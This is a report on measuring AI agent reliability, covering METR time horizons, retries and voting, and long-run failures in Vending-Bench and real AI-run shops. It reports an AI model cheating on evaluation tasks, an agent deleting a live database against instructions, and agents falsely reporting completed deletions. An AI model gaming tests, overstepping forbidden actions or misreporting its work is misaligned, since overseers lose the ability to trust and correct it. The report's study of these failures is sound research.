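For an eight-hour task, the difference between the logarithms is −0.73. Multiplying by 0.4 gives −0.29, which corresponds to a predicted success rate of 43%. If the task takes 289 minutes, the difference is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%.

The agent should fail nearly three in ten one-hour tasks and complete more than four in ten eight-hour ones, so the 289-minute horizon isn't a cutoff. A second agent with the same horizon but a steeper slope of 0.8 should complete 86% of one-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour ones. A shop with many small repairs would much prefer the second agent, but METR's headline figure would be the same for both.

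Marcus considers 50% an arbitrary and low bar, and an agent that fails half the time is indeed unsuitable for most unsupervised work. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter. The 50% horizon is sensible for comparing models because estimating it takes fewer tasks than estimating a horizon at a very high success rate, but it's a poor guide to which tasks to delegate.

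The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. This works well as a rough average. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without this assumption. Difficulty barely changed between two and thirty minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes.

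A model's horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to thirty with much less real improvement than going from thirty minutes to five hours requires, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range between early 2023 and early 2025, so the graph probably exaggerates their progress in those years. Later models were already past that range, so this is no reason to think their growth is exaggerated too. Fithian recommends publishing the horizons with plots of how well the curve fits, which would let readers see this sort of problem.

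### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat, and moved its tests to different software. The first four figures below are from that January, and the last two are from later.

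| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Individual figures are quite uncertain. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, and its estimate for the same model rose by more than half when it changed the tasks and the testing software. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation, a part of the curve-fitting that discourages extreme slopes. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR had originally estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about fourteen and a half hours. The first four rows of the table predate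 the correction.

The statistical uncertainty is larger still. Twelve hours is the central estimate for Opus 4.6, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by drawing thousands of random samples from the task groups, tasks and runs, and fitting the curve again each time. The interval is wide if the horizon changes a lot depending on which tasks are in the sample.

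The rate of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. If a suite contains unusually easy long tasks, every model that can attempt them scores higher, but the comparison between models changes much less. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version.

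ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they should. Recent models' horizons would then be too low compared with older models', and the true growth would be faster than METR reports.

Estimates of the doubling time still differ widely, mainly because they cover different years:

| Models or tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
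|---|---|---|
| Original suite, 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | about 70 days | 37 times |

The 207-day doubling time has a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The very short doubling time on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of repairs to well-known open-source programs, is probably misleading. Its task lengths are estimates of how long someone familiar with the code would need. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates are too low, especially for the easier repairs, which would make the early models' horizons look too short and the growth since then too steep.

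The other rows suggest that progress did speed up around 2024. The correction in March 2026 hardly affects this, since a 20% cut to the newest horizons would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days. But the recent trend is based on fewer models and a shorter period than the long one, and small choices affect it more. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, nine months apart, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. "Roughly every four months" is a fair summary of these estimates, and 89 days is better treated as the fast end of the range.

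Any extrapolation depends heavily on which doubling rate is used. The horizon has to double about 3.4 times to get from sixteen hours to 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues count as a month of work. This would take around ten months at the fastest METR rate in the table and nearly two years at the original rate.

METR models the trend as exponential because, in the data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejects an S-shaped trend because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate where growth would level off. An exponential is a fair description of the past, but a trend that will level off later can look exponential until it does. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of the computing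 budget and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

### Why the measure has reached its limit

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated", meaning that few tasks remain that models fail. Only five of the 228 tasks take people sixteen hours or longer, and METR now warns that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable. There is therefore no sound way to tell whether the true figure for Claude Mythos Preview, reported as "at least 16 hours", is eighteen hours or fifty.

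To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent usually fails. When an agent completes most of the suite, the estimate depends on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. One more success among the five longest tasks could move the estimate by many hours.

The lengths of METR's longest tasks are also not well established, because METR has timed humans on only a few of them and estimated the rest. Better measurements would be slow and expensive, since METR would have to pay several skilled people to spend days on each task, and many of those people would probably fail.

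Marcus argues that the suite can still measure plenty of improvement if one demands 80% or 95% success. He is right that a stricter standard would keep it useful for longer. An agent that completes two-thirds of the sixteen-hour tasks has passed the 50% mark but still fails one in three. But a stricter standard doesn't solve METR's problem, because a few faulty tasks can decide the result when the required success rate is very high.

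Cheating is an even larger source of uncertainty. In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours when runs in which the model cheated were counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out, and over 270 hours when they were counted as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR does not regard these figures as robust.

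For the shop, the lowest figure would be the most useful. An agent that rewrites the discount test has not repaired the discount, so the developer should count the run as a failure. Someone who wants to know what the model is capable of might reasonably object that this understates its ability, because it could have done some of those tasks if cheating had been impossible. Counting the runs as successes has little use except to show how far a careless test could mislead.

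The list of published horizons is also incomplete. In August 2026, METR's tracker had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns against treating its results as a full record of the most capable models. A model may be missing only because METR had no time to test it or had no estimate it was willing to defend.

METR responded to these limits on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to improve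 exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

The open-ended tasks address the objection to automatic scoring more directly than the messiness ratings could. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs and judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

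Models improved even on these tasks. On designing tests, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These grades measure something that the hours don't, but they are hard to plot on the same graph because there is no obvious way to convert a step from one grade to the next into a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

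## How reliably agents succeed

Suppose the shop's developer gives an agent ten repairs that would each take her eight hours, and the agent gets half of them right. It ends all ten with the same confident message. If she checks every repair, at three hours each, and redoes the five bad ones herself, she spends 70 hours instead of 80. If she checks nothing, she saves all 80 hours, but five faulty repairs go live on the shop's website. With an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, checking and redoing would take her 46 hours. Without checks, two faulty repairs would still go live.

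An agent can be worth using under supervision long before it is fit to work alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output before anything happens, but it would be unacceptable as an autonomous system, whose output is the final action.

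### Horizons at 80% and above

Time horizons are much shorter when a higher success rate is required. The forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* quotes METR's original estimate that the model's horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a slightly older OpenAI model, had a shorter 50% horizon but a longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes, so which model looked better depended on the success rate the user needed.

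| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | at least 5 |

The first two rows come from METR's original suite and the last two from the newer one. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 is worked back from an adjusted value in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). As of August 2026, Mythos Preview was the last model METR had added to its tracker.

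The later rows show the 80% horizon growing again after late 2025, when it seemed to have stalled at around half an hour while the 50% horizon jumped. Kwa and colleagues found that over the longer run the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. METR expects similar growth at still higher success rates but doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because it would require very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on.

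### How small errors add up

A small chance of error at each step compounds over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable completes it 90% of the time. On a ten-step task, the same two agents would succeed 90% and 99% of the time, so a short test could easily fail to show how different they are.

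The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent, and that any error ruins the task because the agent can't repair it. The last assumption is often wrong. The coding agent in the shop, for example, runs the tests, sees that one fails and changes the line again. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%.

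The assumption that errors are independent matters nearly as much. Suppose the agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, for an average of 99%. It then completes 57% of 100-step tasks, because most of its errors fall on tasks that it would have failed anyway. The formula explains why long tasks require very low error rates, but it can't predict a particular agent's results unless someone has measured how the agent recovers and where its errors fall.

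### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, turned this idea into a model that METR's data can test. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Its success rate then falls as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

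p = 0.5^(t/h)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time and h is the 50% horizon. An agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two, because an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The horizon at success rate q is h × ln q / ln 0.5, where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times and the 99% horizon is 0.014 times. Ord calculated that, at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, the delay is about two years.

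Ord compared this curve with METR's for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well overall, with one parameter instead of two. He called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal test. Opus 4.5, which came out later, is a hard case for the model:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
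| 90% | 44 minutes | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | about 7 seconds |

METR published only the 50% and 80% values. The other two values in its column are calculated from these with METR's formula. The last one mainly illustrates the risk of extrapolating and is less useful as an estimate of what Opus 4.5 could do.

The 50% horizon has a wide 95% interval, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, but this uncertainty alone can't explain the gap. Even at the bottom of the interval, the predicted 80% horizon would be 35 minutes.

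### What could explain the gap

METR said Opus 4.5's success curve was flatter because the model did relatively well on longer tasks. A reader commented under the forum post that Opus 4.5 succeeded on about half of the tasks that take people four to sixteen hours, but on only a quarter of those that take two to four hours, most of which are in cybersecurity. Few tasks fall in the two-to-four-hour range, so weakness in cybersecurity may have made the model look less reliable in general.

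Failures on very easy tasks can also distort the result. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on the shortest tasks, so a few unexpected failures there flatten the whole curve. To measure this effect, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under fifteen minutes to successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from twelve hours to nine even though the results had only improved.

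Two other faults lower the estimates of 80% horizons. The regularisation mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had made every curve slightly too flat, and the 27-minute figure predates the correction. The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that removing this noise might raise 80% horizons by around 20%, though it can't rule out no change or a 50% rise. These corrections are too small to raise the 27-minute figure to 93 minutes.

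The largest part of the gap may come from differences between tasks. An agent could have a constant failure rate within each task, but a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and a hundred hours on the rest. Its 50% horizon over the whole set would be 4 hours 54 minutes, close to that of Opus 4.5, but its 80% horizon would be only about 44 minutes. Its overall success rate would fall below 80% early because of the hard tasks, then stay near 50% for hours because of the easy ones. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

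In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, which can be written as

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI agents were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is much closer to the reported 27 minutes than the 93 minutes predicted with a constant failure rate. People's results gave a k of about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

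Ord was still puzzled by Opus 4.5. An unusually low k would have explained its gap, but its estimated k was similar to that of other agents. Noise in the original figures may explain part of the puzzle. A METR researcher, replying to Moss (2026) in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, apparently for Opus 4.5 on the newer suite. The curve with k at 0.6 would predict 48 minutes there, while a constant failure rate would predict 103 minutes.

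A k below 1 doesn't prove that an agent's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task. The imaginary agent with two half-lives would also produce a k below 1, although its failure rate never changes during any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no success curve of the kinds used here, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information, because differences between tasks make runs of the same task more likely to have the same outcome.

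Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's repeated runs. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the results pointed to a rising rate. That second finding is fragile because it disappears in the newer data when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times, and because it depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. Even if it holds, it may mean only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time does.

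This dispute matters in practice at high success rates. According to Ord, two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty. A company that needs 99% reliability should therefore test its agent on its own short tasks, because it cannot predict the agent's performance from any published horizon.

### Different tasks and repeated attempts

An average success rate mixes reliability across different tasks with reliability across repeated attempts at the same task. For example, two agents can both average 80% on the same hundred repairs even if one always succeeds at 80 of them and always fails at the other 20, while the other has an 80% chance of success at every repair on every attempt.

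Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

| Measure | Consistent agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| All four attempts succeed (pass^4) | 80% | 41% |
| All eight attempts succeed (pass^8) | 80% | 17% |
| At least one of four succeeds (pass@4) | 80% | 99.8% |

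For a repair that the shop needs only once, the agents are equally good. If the agents process the same kind of refund every day, the consistent agent is much better, because the shop can learn which refunds it handles correctly and give the others to a person. Until then, consistency doesn't reduce mistakes, and both agents will get about 20 of the hundred repairs wrong.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers and must follow a company's rules. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8, the share of tasks on which it succeeded in all eight attempts, was only about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, which means that much of its failure was concentrated on particular tasks.

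Real agents fall between the two imaginary ones. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports a broader count by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that every run had the same result in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

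The same pattern appears in the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. According to Zhao, another analysis of METR's data found that this horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for an agent, a 50% chance of four successes in a row would require an 84% chance on each attempt. The horizon would then be even shorter than the 80% horizon, which is usually four to six times shorter than the 50% one. So agents repeat their successes better than their 80% horizons might suggest, and much of their unreliability comes from tasks they can't do.

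The 80% horizon is also ambiguous because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss distinguishes an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. Hard tasks make the second horizon much shorter. For the model with the 42-minute horizon, his analysis gave about 110 minutes for the average task and 5 minutes for the random one.

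Moss thinks a randomly chosen task is the right standard for practical use, and a statistician who works with METR agreed. But the statistician's model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were several times shorter. One likely reason is that Moss included tasks whose human times are only estimates, and errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty. The standard is sound, but the 5-minute figure is probably too low.

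### Measuring more than success

An agent that is right equally often on Monday and Tuesday may still be hard to trust. It may fail when a customer rephrases a request, or report full confidence in a wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four parts, with twelve measures between them:

- consistency, whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar actions and cost about the same;
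- robustness, whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions;
- predictability, whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right;
- safety, meaning how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

The score for consistent results is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task's value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The consistent agent in the shop would score 1 and the erratic one 0.36. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

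Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and file handling, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 because they contained errors such as wrong answer keys. They also made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data and gave each instruction in five wordings.

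Over those two years, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that solved a task once often failed when they tried it again. Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones, possibly because they can attempt a task in more ways. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when a request was reworded, such as from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

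Predictability has improved in that recent models' average confidence is closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA their confidence has become no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every repair, and gets about 80% of them right, is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a developer choose which repairs to check.

The newest models broke rules least often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

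The headline "small improvements in reliability" could easily mislead someone who read no further. The measures are meant to separate reliability from accuracy, so a model that solves many more tasks than its predecessor can show little gain on them, even though its users will see fewer failures. The study also used only two sets of tasks, with one scaffold for each, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about a whole industry. It is still good evidence that success rates alone don't show whether an agent is ready to work unattended, and its separate measures are more useful than its overall score.

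### Retries, voting and tests

Even an unreliable agent can be part of a reliable system. If the developer has a test that detects every bad repair, she can let the agent keep trying until one passes. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed within five attempts about 97% of the time. On this view, the 50% horizon badly understates what a well-designed system can do.

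How much retrying helps depends on why the agent fails. It greatly improves the erratic agent's success rate but doesn't help the consistent agent, which fails at the same 20 repairs every time. GPT-5's results near its horizon were a mixture of both patterns. If it had a 50% chance on each task in the third where its results were mixed, five attempts with a perfect test would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%, well short of the erratic agent's 97%. A different model, or a hint from the developer, might help more than a sixth attempt.

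The test has to be good too. Suppose it wrongly passes one bad repair in ten. If the agent can't do a repair at all, five attempts give it a 41% chance of getting a bad version through, compared with 10% for a single attempt. Retrying against a weak test makes a bad repair more likely to pass, even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat. The danger is greater still if the agent can edit the test.

In voting, the system runs the agent several times and takes the most common answer, so it needs no test. With five independent attempts and an 80% chance of success on each, a majority is right 94% of the time. At 40%, a majority is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. If the wrong answers differ from each other, the right one can still win with less than half of the votes. If every run makes the same mistake, voting makes that mistake look well supported. The answers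 also have to be comparable. Two correct repairs to the discount may have different code, so the system would have to compare the prices they produce for a set of baskets.

These methods therefore suit software with thorough tests and calculations with a definite answer. They are much weaker for work that is hard to check, such as a marketing plan or a legal opinion, and they are risky when an attempt has effects outside the system. The agent can discard a failed repair to a copy of the checkout program, but it can't recall a refund that has reached a customer's bank. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and retrying the original task would not have restored the data.

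## What goes wrong during a long run, and what keeps an agent going

Suppose the developer now asks the agent to replace the shop's whole payment system, a job that would take a person several weeks. She tells it to keep the old system on until the accountant has closed the month's books. The job takes thousands of steps, so a small chance of error at each step adds up. A long run can also go wrong in ways that a short one can't, because by the thousandth step the agent is working from a shortened record of what it has done, and parts of that record may be false.

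### When the record no longer fits

When a run outgrows the model's context window, some scaffolds drop the oldest text. Others use compaction, in which the model writes a summary and continues from that. The developer's condition came at the start, so a scaffold that drops the oldest text loses it first, unless the original instructions are stored separately. A summary might also leave the condition out, reducing the request to "replace the old payment system". The next summary builds on this one, so the condition won't reappear unless the agent looks up the original message.

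A summary can also record a mistake as fact. If the agent tests refunds for card payments only and writes "refunds work", later steps will treat all refunds as finished. The test output that would have shown the gap is no longer in the record.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how well agents handle simple work over a long run. The agent manages a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices, and it sends a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). The model can process only the latest 30,000 tokens at once, but it can store notes elsewhere. Each model had five runs, and one person played for five hours for comparison.

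Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, against $844 for the person. These totals overstate the model's lead, because the person played for only 67 simulated days, while Claude kept selling for an average of 102. Claude's results varied greatly between runs, and in the worst one it sold nothing.

Backlund and Petersson concluded that running out of memory doesn't explain the breakdowns. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. When they gave GPT-4o mini different amounts of memory, it did worse with more memory.

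This is good evidence that agents don't fail only because the text gets too long, but weaker evidence that forgetting plays no part. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped on average after the memory had filled, when the scaffold was already dropping old messages. The experiment also didn't test compaction, since the scaffold just cut off the old text.

### From one false fact to a breakdown

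Most of the breakdowns began with a trivial mistake. For example, a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to fill the machine. The goods weren't due until later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have waited a few hours or checked again.

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent treated this error as a disaster and announced it was closing the business. When the $2 daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, just before a delivery, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It wrote to the supplier every day, and the deadlines in its legal threats shrank from thirty days to one second. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent started typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages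 until the simulation ended.

Agents occasionally recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, but more than 800 messages later it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to fill the machine. It tried again and made some sales. The email had been in its inbox for much of that time, so the agent needed only to reread it, not learn a new skill.

### Errors that lead to more errors

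*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely, using a task designed to require no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total.

Suppose the running total should be 7 but the model writes 8. If the next number is 20, then 28 counts as correct because the model added correctly to its own total. One mistake therefore doesn't make every later turn wrong. If the risk of error were the same at every turn, the share of correct turns would stay level.

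Accuracy fell as the turns went on. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through fifteen turns without a mistake. When Sinha and colleagues tested looking up and adding separately, the models did both almost perfectly. They had trouble keeping track of the total while doing the rest.

The decline could come from the growing length of the record or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no mistakes in the record, small models still did worse than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). But models of every size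 did worse as the share of wrong answers rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer. They were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging, because most leading models now work this way. However, the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why those answers did no harm. The agent replacing the payment system can't ignore its earlier work, because it has to build on it.

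Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs from more realistic tests. They judged that the failure resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA, the test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of simulated household tasks. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. This suggests that agents often repeat failed actions, but it doesn't establish that self-conditioning is the cause, because an agent may also repeat a search when it has no better idea.

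### Drift, and notes that the agent doesn't read

An agent can also work steadily on the wrong problem. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's second-shortest run, the machine sold little because the agent hadn't worked out how to stock it. The agent attributed the low sales to the location, looked into permits for a new one and set up meetings about other kinds of business.

Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, has since put agents in charge of real businesses. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, describes Mona, an agent that manages a café in Stockholm. After noticing in the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, Mona stopped ordering them and other fresh food. By November, the only food on display was a long-lasting wrapped chocolate ball, and people who came in for lunch were walking out. The explanation comes from a barista,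 so Mona may have had other reasons. As described, this is a clear case of drift, in which avoiding waste, a sensible part of the job, displaced the aim of running a profitable café. The payment agent could drift in a similar way by removing a payment method because its tests kept failing.

Written instructions prevent drift only if the agent rereads them. In the vending simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries but never retrieved any of them. Luna, an agent that runs a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs, wrote an attendance policy after the shop opened in April 2026 and then lost track of it. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs' staff eventually told Luna to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still suitable.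 Luna then recommended dismissal, which the staff reviewed and carried out. A report that an AI "runs a shop" could easily leave out this intervention, because the staff gave the agent no new information.

### False completion and failing to ask for help

Eventually the agent reports that the new payment system is ready, but the report may be false. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases in which an agent reported success but the state of the computer contradicted it. The study used six agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Each had its own computer, email account, chat access and memory files. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail.

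One agent had agreed to protect a secret in an email but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In other cases, agents said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. These examples show that false reports of completion occur outside artificial tests, but not how often, because the researchers looked for individual failures rather than counting successes.

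Shapira and colleagues place the agents at Level 2 of an autonomy scale by Mirsky, a co-author of the paper. The agents could send emails, run commands and manage files on their own, but they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner, as Level 3 requires.

Yet these agents also asked for help too often, requesting detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act independently. The software let them continue without a prompt, through a check-in every thirty minutes and tasks scheduled for particular times, but the agents rarely used either to advance a project. Both features had bugs, which may explain part of this, but the pattern continued after an update.

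The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor guide to its judgement. The payment agent might ask the developer what to name a file and then switch off the old system without asking. The agent that wrote to the FBI asked for help with a fee it was supposed to pay, but not with the delivery it had misunderstood. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times at Luna's shop because the agent didn't reliably follow employment law, and an agent won't ask a lawyer about a legal problem it doesn't recognise.

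### How newer models do over a simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the vending test, is harder and longer. Each run covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. Its score is the money in its account at the end.

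The latest results, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), show large differences between models:

| Model | Approximate average balance after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas every model in the original test used its tools much less after about 120 days. This is probably the clearest evidence that agents have become better at keeping going. Still, a new model may not always improve on the last. Claude Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5, although the difference may be chance because Opus 5's average has a margin of error of about $2,100.

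Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that. The comparison is rough because the $63,000 is an estimate, not a result from human players. Much of the gap may come from bad bargaining rather than losing track of the work. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer test with vending machines at several sites, notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

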